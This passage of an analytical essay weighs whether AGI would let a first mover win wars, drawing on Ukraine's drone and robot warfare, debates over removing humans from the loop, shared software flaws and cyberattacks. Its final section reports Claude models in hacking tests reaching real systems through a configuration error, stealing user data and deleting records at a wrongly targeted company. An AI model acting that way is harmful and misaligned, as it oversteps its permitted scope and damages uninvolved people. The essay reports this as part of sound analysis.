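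Scarce information also limits what a single, highly capable AI could do at headquarters. Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. AI could make both headquarters and front-line units more capable, but each would still know things the other didn't.

### Why prepared defences hold

An attacker that finds a defender still has to take ground from it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that since 1914, firepower has made it suicidal to move in large groups in the open. Armies that learned to survive used a set of methods he calls the modern system.

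A defender using these methods spreads its troops out under cover, so that no single shell or missile can kill many of them. It arranges its positions one behind another over many kilometres and keeps reserves in the rear. An attacker that breaks through the front line meets more defenders behind it. As the attacker advances, it gets further from its guns and supplies, while the defender's reserves move to block the gap.

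Attackers can use the modern system too. They advance in small groups, use the terrain for cover, and pin down the defenders with fire from artillery, tanks and aircraft. This can succeed, but it takes time and great skill. According to Biddle, new technology has made surprisingly little difference when both armies have mastered these methods, but it has become steadily more deadly to armies that haven't. This supports Weisiger's expectation that AI will widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones.

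Biddle also doubts that anyone can forecast wars well by counting weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, even the closest prediction of American casualties was more than double the real number, and most were more than ten times the real number. He finds that the standard measures of military strength predict the winner no better than a coin flip.

Biddle applied his argument to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943, and Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Ukrainian artillery was causing about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this increase as the continuation of a slow trend.

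When Biddle wrote, some people thought artillery caused 80% to 90% of Ukrainian casualties. By 2025, drones were attacking 80% to 85% of front-line targets, according to *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), a report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv. The war's main weapon had changed in about two years, yet neither army had broken through. Biddle therefore seems to have been more accurate about the results of new technology than about how much the weapons would change.

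### Whether drones could restore the offensive

Those who expect AI to favour the attacker think that AI surveillance could find hidden defenders and that massed drones could then destroy them. In their view, cover would no longer hide troops, and reserves would come under attack as soon as they moved.

Dispersal may already be failing to protect troops. It works well against weapons that are expensive or can kill many people at once, because using them on a few soldiers is wasteful. An army with millions of cheap drones can hunt soldiers one at a time. An article in Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian drone units kept claiming many kills when Russian troops were at their most dispersed. The article notes that its data can't prove dispersal is failing, since better drones, more Russian attacks or less cover in winter might also explain the figures.

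So far, however, drones in Ukraine have done more to stop attacks than to enable them. According to the Russian defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025), neither side can mass its forces at the front or for 10 to 15 kilometres behind it. Davis likewise says that an infantry company has to gather to take a position, and that drones can destroy the company if it then stays together to hold the position.

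Pukhov thinks tanks won't be able to break far through a defence again unless one army's drones completely dominate the front line and the area behind it. If he is right, an attacker with AGI would need to blind the defender and suppress its drones over a wide area, and keep doing so while its own troops gathered, attacked and moved on. Having better drones, or somewhat more of them, wouldn't be enough.

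The fighting in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 shows what a smaller advantage can achieve. Russia advanced at Pokrovsk in late 2025 only after months of attacks on Ukrainian supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025). By May 2026 Ukraine had regained the overall advantage in drones and could strike Russian forces far behind the front. The institute's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine had resumed small armoured attacks and that Russian gains were close to zero. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine's New Air-Power Paradigm*, Ukraine was retaking more ground than it was losing for the first time since 2023.

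Even so, the institute judged that neither side could yet carry out large, deep manoeuvres. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) likewise warned against confusing a tactical advantage in drones with a strategic breakthrough. The lead in drones has therefore gained Ukraine some ground and a good deal of initiative, but it has not broken a prepared defence. This gives Weisiger some support, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because Ukraine's lead was fairly small and its enemy used similar technology.

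### How fast each side adapts

Weisiger's point about countermeasures is a claim about how often one side introduces something new, how soon the other copies or counters it, and how quickly factories can replace the machines both sides are losing.

Davis reports that in the contest between drones and electronic jamming in Ukraine, each side has often adapted to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. When jammers blocked the radio links that controlled drones, the operators changed frequencies, and the jammers followed. Both armies then found ways around jamming, such as guiding a drone through a long fibre-optic cable. Countermeasures also weakened expensive weapons. The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher for guided rockets, in June 2022. Biddle reported that by August 2023 Russia was routinely jamming the satellite signals that guided the rockets, which made them much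 less accurate.

An attacker's advantage depends more on how fast it introduces new weapons relative to how fast the enemy counters them than on either speed alone. Suppose the attacker introduces a new weapon every 24 weeks and the enemy takes 12 weeks to counter each one. The attacker then has an advantage half the time. If AGI lets it introduce a new weapon every six weeks, it will usually have two that the enemy can't yet counter. But if the enemy's own AI cuts its response time to three weeks, the attacker will again have an advantage only half the time.

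The attacker also needs time to build each weapon in quantity. If that takes eight weeks and the enemy sees the weapon on the first day, the attacker has only four weeks to use it at full strength. The attacker could get all 12 weeks by secretly building a stockpile before first using the weapon.

Twelve weeks is short compared with four years of war in Ukraine, but France fell in six weeks. An attacker that had prepared several surprises and used them all at once might win before the first countermeasure arrived. Weisiger's argument works best for a defender that survives the opening weeks. But some responses take much less than 12 weeks. Biddle thinks the most important adaptations are changes in behaviour, such as spreading out and taking cover, and an army can practise these before a war starts.

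Some countermeasures take much longer, or cost too much. Davis notes that developers have been promising lasers against drones in "a couple years" for more than a decade. The US Navy has defended ships in the Red Sea with interceptors costing over $15 million each, while the drones used by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, cost between $2,000 and $20,000. Interceptors that cost more than 750 times as much as the drones may work for a while, but a country can't rely on them in a long war.

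### Replacing what is lost

According to Horwood and colleagues, production decided the air war over Germany in 1944 more than fighting quality. In the first half of that year, the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft over Germany by day and lost 2,010 of its own. But the Americans could replace their losses and expand. They flew about 560,000 combat sorties in the European theatre in 1944, up from 50,000 the year before. German factories were still producing aircraft, but the Luftwaffe no longer had enough pilots or fuel to use them. AI could remove the shortage of pilots, but the aircraft would still need fuel.

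Drones are much easier to replace than fighters. KSE Institute estimates that Ukraine can make 10 million drones a year. By Davis's figures, one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones, which would destroy 13 targets even if only one in ten succeeded.

High drone output can depend on foreign parts. Kasapoglu warns in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine relies heavily on Chinese sensors, motors, batteries and rare earths. A state that relied on its enemy for drone parts could run out of them soon after war began. There is also a trade-off between variety and quantity. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia has standardised on a few drone models, while Ukraine uses dozens or even hundreds. More models give an army more chances to find something that works, but they make production, training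 and repair harder. An army whose AGI redesigned its drones every week would face these difficulties in an extreme form.

Better decisions can partly make up for a shortage of factories. A force that receives 10,000 new machines a week and loses a fifth of its machines each week will settle at about 50,000. If AGI halved the loss rate by using the machines better, the same factories could support 100,000. In a long war, doubling production would have the same effect. Resupply would limit an army built around AGI, as Weisiger argues, but the limit depends on how well the AGI uses its machines.

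### What AGI would speed up

AGI would speed up the analysis and design of countermeasures more than their production and delivery. Suppose a new countermeasure takes 12 weeks, with eight for analysis and design and four for production and delivery. Doing the analysis and design ten times faster would cut the total to 4.8 weeks, and doing them instantly would cut it to four. Even an enormous lead in intelligence would therefore make the cycle at most three times faster, unless robots also sped up the factories, as people who believe in an industrial explosion expect.

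The lead would be larger where an improvement consists only of software. A new way to avoid jamming or recognise decoys might reach every drone in the force within hours. An enemy without AGI would have to find out what had changed, devise a response and test it, all at human speed. Software is therefore where the first mover could most plausibly innovate faster than a peer could respond. But ordinary AI would also help the defender a good deal here, and by the time any state has AGI, its rivals will probably have AI that is nearly as good.

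The defender also has the advantage of not starting from nothing. Once a weapon appears on the battlefield, the defender knows that it is possible and may have wreckage to examine. Copying usually takes less thought than inventing, so AGI might save the inventor more time than the imitator. A superintelligence might design weapons that human engineers couldn't understand even with a sample. The defender would then need to find a countermeasure that worked without knowing why, as armies have sometimes done with nets and smoke.

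Fearon, in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, gives more weight to the limits of organisations than to those of factories. Even if AGI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, he writes, someone would still have to turn them into factories and production processes, with "a thousand tiny policy decisions" along the way. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more before using the swarms in battle. The people involved want different things and know things they don't share, and Fearon argues that there are hard limits on how well any process can combine what they know into a single course of action.

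The country with the best AI may be badly placed to overcome this. According to KSE Institute, the American procurement system was designed for complex weapons that take many years to develop, and is mismatched to the threats it now has to meet. Burdette and colleagues conclude that the side that carries out the transition best might gain the advantage, even if the other side has better algorithms.

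Fearon's objection is a strong argument against a sudden victory soon after the invention of AGI. It is less convincing over several years, because organisations change under pressure. Ukraine's army and industry learned to design, build and use drones by the million while fighting a war. AGI could also take over much of the planning, purchasing and coordination that now takes committees months. Handing over more of these decisions would reduce delays from human disagreement, but it would also make a government more dependent on a system it had never tested in a war against a peer.

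## What changes when forces are fully autonomous

A government could take people out of the fighting as well as the planning. In a fully autonomous force, machines manoeuvre, select targets and attack them without human direction. No country has an army like this yet. Weisiger's examples come from wars that people fought, so some of the limits he describes might not apply to such an army.

### Which limits depend on people

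An army of robots would still face the battlefield problems that Weisiger's argument relies on: enemies who adapt, defences that are dangerous to approach and machines that need replacing. Weisiger never mentions fear, fatigue, training or a country's tolerance of casualties. The table adds these human limits because they have decided many battles.

| Limit | Depends on people? | What full autonomy changes |
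|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Yes | Machines can react in a fraction of a second |
| Fear | Yes | Machines don't panic, flee or surrender |
| Fatigue | Yes | Machines need power and repairs instead of sleep |
| Training | Yes | An army can copy a skill to every machine at once |
| Tolerance of casualties | Yes | Losses cost money and factory time instead of soldiers' lives |
| Enemy adaptation | No | The enemy still responds, perhaps faster |
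| Missing information | No | Machines can't see what the enemy hides or has not yet chosen |
| Supply | No | The army needs more machines, because nothing else can fight |
| Physics | No | Range, weather, terrain and battery life still apply |

Removing human limits would not always help the attacker. Attackers have often won by frightening defenders into running or giving up. At Sedan in 1940, a French division fled from tanks that had not yet crossed the river. Machines would have stayed in position, so an attacker facing an autonomous defence would have to destroy them, jam them or cut off their power.

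Autonomy may help most with training. A fighter pilot needs years of practice, but once a program can fly one aircraft, it can fly every aircraft of that type. An army would also keep all its experience even if half its machines were destroyed.

Better software can't remove physical limits, such as fog that blocks an ordinary camera's view. On 13 November 2026, Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in Ukraine under fog. Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

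A fully autonomous army would depend more on its supply of robots than armies do now, because it could not send soldiers instead when the robots ran out. Ukraine claims to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). These numbers are rough, since the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022.

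### The case for taking people out of the loop

Military writers distinguish three levels of human control over a weapon. A person "in the loop" approves each attack. A person "on the loop" watches the machines and can step in. When people are "out of the loop", the machines fight without them.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any country that has people approve its machines' decisions, or even supervise them, will lose. He imagines a war between two countries with AGI. In the first seconds, software agents defend their own networks and attack the enemy's, while satellites fight a similar battle in space. Thousands of swarms follow, each made up of thousands of drones. Some drones are sent only to be shot down, so that they can report what hit them and where it came from.

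A second wave of several million drones uses that information to attack the most valuable targets, blind the enemy's sensors and open corridors for missiles and aircraft. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 drones at its first target, software immediately reassigns the rest. The system also analyzes what has worked and rewrites its own programs. Lacey thinks it might fight ten times better by the end of the first day than at the start.

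No human could follow this battle, let alone control it. Lacey expects that if one side slowed down so that a person could intervene, the other would shatter its forces. People would still decide whether to start the war, but they would give no further orders once it began. They would set out the objectives and limits beforehand, in a document that Lacey expects to be tens of thousands of pages long.

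Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described a possible "battlefield singularity" in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. This is the point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to respond. He doesn't think most armies want to reach it. But if a rival hands its decisions to machines, they may have to keep up, because machines decide faster, even if their decisions are worse.

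Scharre expects the biggest change to come in command. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions because nobody can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. He compares a swarm to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Human teams would find this chaotic, but machines could share out the balls perfectly.

A small part of war is already autonomous. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles when a crew would be too slow. Militaries have rarely used such systems in automatic mode in combat, and there have been accidents. In 2003, American Patriot air defences attacked friendly forces.

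Scharre thinks the change will take several decades, while Lacey is writing about wars soon after 2030. They also differ on how much control people should give up. Scharre sees value in keeping people in control, perhaps the way a coach directs a team from the sideline.

One of his reasons is the risk of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Something similar happens in a flash crash, when trading programs react to each other within milliseconds and prices collapse. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but nobody has that power over a battle. This would be a serious problem for an aggressor that wants only one province, because it has to be able to stop fighting once it has taken it. If its machines respond to every counterattack before its leaders have heard about it, they could turn a small war into a nuclear one.

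People can also notice when a machine has made a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated to Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His instructions were to report this, and his superiors would probably have retaliated if he had. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he correctly concluded that the alarm was false. The system had no way to check its own warning. A future AGI might reason as well as Petrov did, but as Scharre points out, nobody can test a system on real surprise attacks.

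### Where speed stops helping

Waiting for human approval is more dangerous when everything else happens quickly. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h towards a target 10 km away, and an operator needs 30 seconds to approve the attack. The flight takes six minutes, so removing the operator would shorten the attack by only 8%. But if a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second appears 30 km from a ship, it will hit in 30 seconds, and a captain who takes 30 seconds to decide can't stop it. Lacey is right about cases like the missile, but in much of war, as with the drone, human approval takes only a small part of the total time.

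People can also share the work. If each of 10,000 attacks needs 30 seconds of somebody's attention, the total is about 83 hours, but 1,000 operators could finish in five minutes. Lacey reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that one person could control 110 drones 97% of the time. At that ratio, about 9,000 people could supervise a million drones, and a great power could easily supply that many. But they could not agree on a joint plan within seconds, so the case for leaving people out is strongest when a swarm has to act as a single unit.

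AI has already made finding targets much faster. Lacey writes that Smart Maven, an American system that combines hundreds of data sources, made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude made it ten times faster again. The United States used this system to carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. A team of people could still review each strike at that pace.

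Human review can become a formality well before it becomes impossible. Early in the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system reportedly identified people to attack so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each one. A commander can't check much in that time, so an army could formally require human approval and still have most of the risks of autonomy.

Ammunition is another limit. Lacey's battle begins with two waves of "a few million" drones each. If each wave had three million, both would use up nine months of Ukraine's production, which he puts at eight million a year. He thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions, but even at 300 million a year, replacing one wave would take almost four days. After the opening exchange, stockpiles and factories would set the pace of the war, as Weisiger argues. Lacey accepts much of this, conceding that losses could exhaust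 both sides' drones and missiles before either wins, and that soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground.

The advantage of speed also shrinks when both sides have it. If one side's software decides in one millisecond and the other's in ten, the difference doesn't matter when a drone needs six minutes to arrive. It might matter in cyberspace, where no vehicle has to reach a target. Lacey assumes that both sides have AGI and says that victory may depend on the enemy's system improving more slowly. An attacker would have to know beforehand that this would happen, and Lacey doesn't explain how it could know.

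Lacey's argument is much stronger when only one side has automated. A state that insisted on human approval for every interceptor could lose its air defences in minutes. But the defender would not need AGI to avoid this, since warships have had automatic modes for over 40 years. His argument is therefore a good reason for every state to automate the fastest parts of its defence, and once the likely victims have done so, an aggressor gains much less from speed.

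### Ukraine's robots in 2026

The war in Ukraine provides far more evidence about robot warfare than any other war, but most of it is about machines that people steer remotely. Ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions there in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). A battalion commander in Ukraine's Third Army Corps said robots handled about 80% of the corps' front-line logistics (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026).

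Ukraine has turned to machines partly because it is short of soldiers. In February, Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'* that analysts put the shortfall at 300,000. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters were holding 5 to 10 km of front, or one person for every 400 to 800 metres. Drones, ground robots, sensors, mines and artillery did the rest of the defending.

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes one of the new robot attacks. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya and hidden in small buildings. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns. Operators control such robots through Starlink, a satellite internet service that is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Starlink blocked Russian military use in February 2026, which gave Ukraine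 an advantage. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam the service.

Jamming gives armies a reason to automate besides faster reactions. An autonomous robot can keep operating when the enemy cuts its communications link, which would make a remote-controlled robot useless. Great powers at war would probably attack each other's satellites and radio links from the first day, so they would have even more reason to automate than Ukraine does.

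#### Operation Vivaldi

The Third Army Corps used robots heavily in Operation Vivaldi, a series of attacks near Lyman in the Donetsk region. The corps announced the operation on 15 September 2026, but commanders say it began in the spring, and its fourth and last phase ended in October.

Most of the figures for the operation are the corps' own claims. It says it took back 16 settlements and 277 square kilometres, an area about 17 km across. In *Ukraine's Biggest Military Success of 2026*, Revishvili (2026) reports claims by the corps' commanders that they killed more than 8,000 Russians, captured about 270 and struck 1,800 artillery systems. Only about a fifth of those systems were complete losses, and many of the others returned to action within hours or months.

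Nobody has independently verified the Russian losses, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Vivaldi Reclaimed 277 Square Kilometers and 16 Settlements* (2026). Outside observers do confirm that Ukraine gained ground. DeepState, which maps the front, reported the recapture of several of the villages. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the operation had defeated the northern half of a Russian plan to encircle the cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk.

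Soldiers made these advances after robots opened the way. Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, credits infantry in armoured trucks with reversing a year of Russian gains. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers before the soldiers rode in to hold the ground. Heavy drones also dropped ground robots up to 10 km behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Had a Secret Weapon*. Progress was sometimes very slow. The corps needed more than a month to take Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometres.

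The ground robots in Vivaldi seem to have been remote-controlled, since Noone reported midway through the operation that Ukraine's robots relied on human operators. Even so, the corps' commander, Andriy Biletsky, said speed was the key to the fourth phase, according to h.ua's *ISW* (2026). His troops achieved that speed with people making the decisions, which supports Weisiger's view that many of the benefits of speed come before AGI.

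#### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

A few weeks later, the same corps reportedly attacked Russian positions near Lyman without sending any soldiers. On 6 November, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* repeated Russian social media reports that two of the 28 robots had automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight were explosive charges on wheels or tracks. People controlled the robots remotely, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), a Ukrainian report in Russian that calls the attack the first assault in history by robots alone.

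Russian drones stopped an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian robots, sent without soldiers. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is making tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack could succeed. That may be so, but Russia can build more drones too.

Faster decisions would probably not have saved this assault. The robots had to drive across open ground under enemy drones, and the 18 with anti-tank launchers had 36 shots between them. Autonomy would have helped if the Russians had jammed the robots, but the reports don't mention jamming. The attack was also tiny compared with Lacey's scenario, so it is weak evidence of what a million coordinated machines could do.

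#### Autonomous targeting and swarms

There is much less evidence about machines that choose their own targets. Noone writes that fully autonomous aerial drones are increasingly common on both sides, but he gives no numbers and doesn't say how well they perform. Ground robots are further behind, because even the latest machine vision works poorly on the churned-up land between the armies. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told him that Ukraine would probably solve this problem "at scale".

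Flying alone is also much simpler for a drone than fighting as part of a swarm. Scharre said in October 2025 that most Ukrainian drones were remote-controlled and didn't really cooperate. He expects far more dramatic effects from 10,000 drones that coordinate than from 10,000 that each look for a target on their own. A coordinated swarm could attack from several directions at once, repair gaps in its communications and respond to the enemy as a group. Ukraine's experience with remote-controlled drones therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change when swarms arrive, though it shows how quickly a capable enemy responds to each new machine.

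### When every machine has the same flaw

An army that copies a skill to all its machines will also copy any mistakes in that skill. Weisiger warns that enemies may find blind spots in a military AGI, which would do much more harm in an army with no human soldiers.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 machines, and each has a 10% chance of breaking down from a fault that doesn't affect the others, such as a bad motor. About 100 will fail, and the chance of losing more than 150 is less than one in a million.

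Now suppose that the motors are perfect but all 1,000 machines run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that the enemy has found a way to make it fail. The average loss is still 100, but either all the machines work or none do. If the attacker's plan needs 850 working machines, the force with bad motors will almost certainly have enough, while the force with shared software has a 10% chance of having none. Spare machines would not help, because they would have the same flaw.

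The attacker could reduce the risk of total failure by using several designs, each with its own software. In the table, each design has a 10% chance of failing completely, independently of the others.

| Force of 1,000 machines | Average loss | Chance of losing more than 150 | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine fails independently | 100 | Less than 1 in a million | Almost zero |
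| One design with a shared flaw | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Two designs | 100 | 19% | 1% |
| Ten designs | 100 | 26% | About 1 in 7,000 |

Using more designs of machine makes a total collapse much less likely, but makes it more likely that at least part of the force will fail. An attacker that needs 850 of its 1,000 machines therefore does worse with ten designs than with one, unless it also buys a larger force. A defender that can hold out with only half its machines does far better with ten.

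The ten programs would need very different designs. Even then, they might share a weakness if one AGI wrote them all, just as KataGo and a Go program with a different kind of neural network both lost to versions of the same attack.

An attacker also can't know whether the right figure is 10%. Engineers can measure how often motors fail by running them until they break, but this kind of testing can't count the weaknesses that the enemy has found and they have missed. The enemy has every reason to keep those secret until the invasion begins. A system that rewrote itself during the war, as in Lacey's scenario, might remove a flaw before the enemy used it, but it might also send a new flaw to every machine within minutes. Lacey accepts that AGI systems could be brittle and collapse when they met something outside their training.

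Human armies have shared flaws too, as the French plans of 1940 showed. But soldiers differ from one another, and some will act on their own initiative, like the eleven Germans who knocked out the bunkers at Sedan. Identical machines would not vary in this way, so they could all act like the best of those men or all wait for orders.

Shared flaws are especially bad for an aggressor, who needs to know in advance that an attack is likely to succeed. Autonomy would improve the average result of an attack but make the worst result worse and harder to estimate.

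### Whether autonomy favours attack or defence

In Ukraine, drones have so far helped defenders more than attackers, because they reveal an assault before it starts. Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't hide the assault, as the attack by 28 robots near Lyman showed.

Defending is also easier for a machine than attacking. The commander of NC13, the Third Army Corps' strike-robot unit, said in an interview that his soldiers had held a position for 45 days in 2025 with a single robot armed with a machine gun (Tucha 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). A robot that waits for the enemy has to recognise a target and shoot it, while one that attacks also has to find a way through mud, craters and mines. Autonomous robots will therefore probably be good enough to defend on land before they are good enough to attack.

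This order could matter a good deal to a first mover, because if its rivals can line their borders with cheap guns that operate around the clock, invasion will already be harder by the time anyone has robots that can carry one out. The guns would need ammunition, power and protection from drones, but so would the invader's robots, which would be further from home.

Once machines can cross difficult ground by themselves, several of the attacker's disadvantages would shrink. An attacking robot operates closer to the enemy's jammers than a defending one, so it gains more from not needing a radio link. A swarm could also start scattered over a wide area and come together only at the target, giving the defender less warning than a column of vehicles does. And robots can take over the most dangerous parts of an assault. One battalion commander in Vivaldi said that mines had caused 80% of Ukrainian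 casualties, according to EconoTimes. An army that sent only robots through minefields would avoid most such losses.

Machines would also let a commander press on with attacks that human soldiers would refuse to continue. But the defender's machines would likewise keep fighting until they were destroyed. The attacker would therefore have to destroy them, which usually takes longer and uses more ammunition than breaking the morale of human troops.

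When both sides are fully autonomous, the defender seems likely to gain more on land, where it can hide and wait, than in the air or at sea, where there is less cover. Scharre notes that Ukraine sank or damaged several Russian warships, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. This shows that cheap attackers can beat expensive targets at sea. But Ukraine was defending itself, and an invasion fleet would be the kind of expensive target that drone boats are good at sinking.

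### War without casualties

Autonomy could make wars of aggression more likely even if it gave the attacker no better chance of winning. Ukraine's strategy in early 2026 depended on making Russia lose too many soldiers to keep advancing. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said Russia was losing 156 soldiers for every square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, according to Livingstone. He wanted to raise that to more than 200, at which point he thought further advance would become impossible.

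At 200 casualties per square kilometre, an attacker would lose 200,000 soldiers taking 1,000 square kilometres. Losing the same number of robots at $30,000 each would cost $6 billion. A rich country might well pay that for land it badly wanted. Fedorov's strategy could still work against robots, but the defender would have to destroy them faster than the attacker could build them.

Remote-controlled robots may already be reducing the casualties from attacking. Yevhen Dykyi, a Ukrainian veteran, claims that the units attacking in Vivaldi suffered less than a tenth as many casualties as the Russian defenders, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops achieved historic 10-to-1 casualty ratio in Vivaldi push* (2026). He gave no figures for Ukrainian losses. The unit NC13 says it has saved 6,000 lives, but its commander explained that this counts the people its robots replaced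 on missions. Many of them would presumably have survived. The commander used to need up to eight soldiers to destroy a dugout and the infantry inside it, and now sends two explosive robots.

A simple bargaining model shows how lower costs could lead to war. Suppose two states are arguing over a prize worth 100 to each of them, and each would have a 50% chance of winning it in a war. If fighting would cost each side 30, each can expect 50 − 30 = 20 from a war. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful deal that gives each of them more than 20. That leaves a wide range of possible deals, in which the attacker gets anywhere between 20 and 80.

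If autonomous forces cut the cost of war to 5 for each side, both sides will accept only deals that give the attacker between 45 and 55. A small misjudgement of the attacker's chance of winning can then rule out every deal. If the attacker thinks its chance is 60% and the defender thinks it is 45%, the attacker will insist on at least 55 and the defender will offer no more than 50. When war cost each side 30, the same disagreement would still have left any deal between 30 and 75 acceptable to both.

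If only the attacker has autonomous forces, any deal that gives it between 45 and 80 will avoid war, but the minimum the defender has to give up rises from 20 to 45. The first mover could therefore profit from threats without having a decisive advantage, as long as the defender believed them and gave in.

The model leaves out some reasons for caution. An attacker without soldiers at the front still has citizens, factories and data centres at home, and a victim that can't kill enemy soldiers may decide to bomb those instead. Casualties also don't restrain every government. Russia kept attacking while losing 156 soldiers per square kilometre, so autonomy might do more there to relieve a shortage of soldiers than to remove a political restraint. The change would probably be greatest in countries where voters punish leaders for military deaths.

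Scharre sees arguments both ways on whether AI will make war more common. Better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder to prepare. For example, American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022 and warned its allies. But software is harder to compare than aircraft and tanks, and leaders may trust their own machines too much, as some Tesla drivers did with fatal results. If autonomy makes war cheaper and the odds harder to judge, two states will have fewer deals that both prefer to war, and they will disagree more often about who would win.

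## Whether AGI could disarm an enemy before it fights

An aggressor would risk much less if it could disarm its enemy first. It might try to shut down the enemy's forces and economy with a cyberattack, or to destroy its nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Weisiger expects AGI to excel at hacking but doubts it could leave an enemy defenceless, because no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society and air gaps protect critical systems.

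### Why past cyberattacks are a weak guide

Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected a sweeping and decisive cyber offensive. CNAS (2025) attributes much of this to the labour required. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when the army needs it. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, adds that attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to work within complicated secrecy rules. He expects AI agents to help most with the shortage of experts.

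If a shortage of experts held Russia back, we can learn little from its record in Ukraine about an attacker with a million of them. AI also became much better at hacking during 2025 and 2026. According to Just Security, the AI security firm Irregular found that leading models solved almost none of its expert-level challenges until mid-2025, but 60% of them by late autumn. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded that the AI of April 2026 made cyberattacks possible for many more people, including those without special expertise.

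No country is likely to keep this ability to itself for long. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, in most assessments, China is expected to match the most capable American hacking models in just under a year, if it hasn't already.

### Break-ins in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them a real connection. A single copy of a model carried out each break-in, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

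In the incidents, AI broke into real systems without human help in about a day, and a state could run thousands of copies at once. The incidents are much weaker evidence about war, because Anthropic describes no attack on a military network. The AI also confused two targets with similar names, and a general who wants to switch off one country's radars can't use a system that makes that mistake.

AI might also find a flaw in software that many websites share. A government that kept the flaw secret might be able to break into all of them at once, though most websites don't control power stations or missiles.

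### Breaking in and switching off

Breaking into many systems is much easier than disabling a country at a chosen hour. A spy who gets into 18 of 20 networks has done very well, but an attacker who needs the enemy's air defences, communications and power grid to fail together may need all 20, and has to keep that access secret until the attack.

Suppose the attacker has one way into each of 20 critical networks. Each month, there is a 2% chance that the defender closes any given way in, perhaps just by updating its software. After six months, the attacker will still have access to about 18 networks on average, but the chance that it can reach all 20 is only 9%.

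AGI could improve these odds by finding several routes into each network. With three independent routes into each, the attacker would have a 97% chance of still being able to reach all 20 networks after six months. But it would have 60 routes to keep secret, and would lose about seven of them in that time. If the defender recognised even one as preparation for war, it could go on alert and search for the rest.

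An attacker with access to the enemy's networks also has to make the attack work. It can't rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery, so it has to practise on copies built from whatever it knows about them. Fearon points out that any disruption to an enemy's command and communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with something else, such as an air strike or the overthrow of the government.

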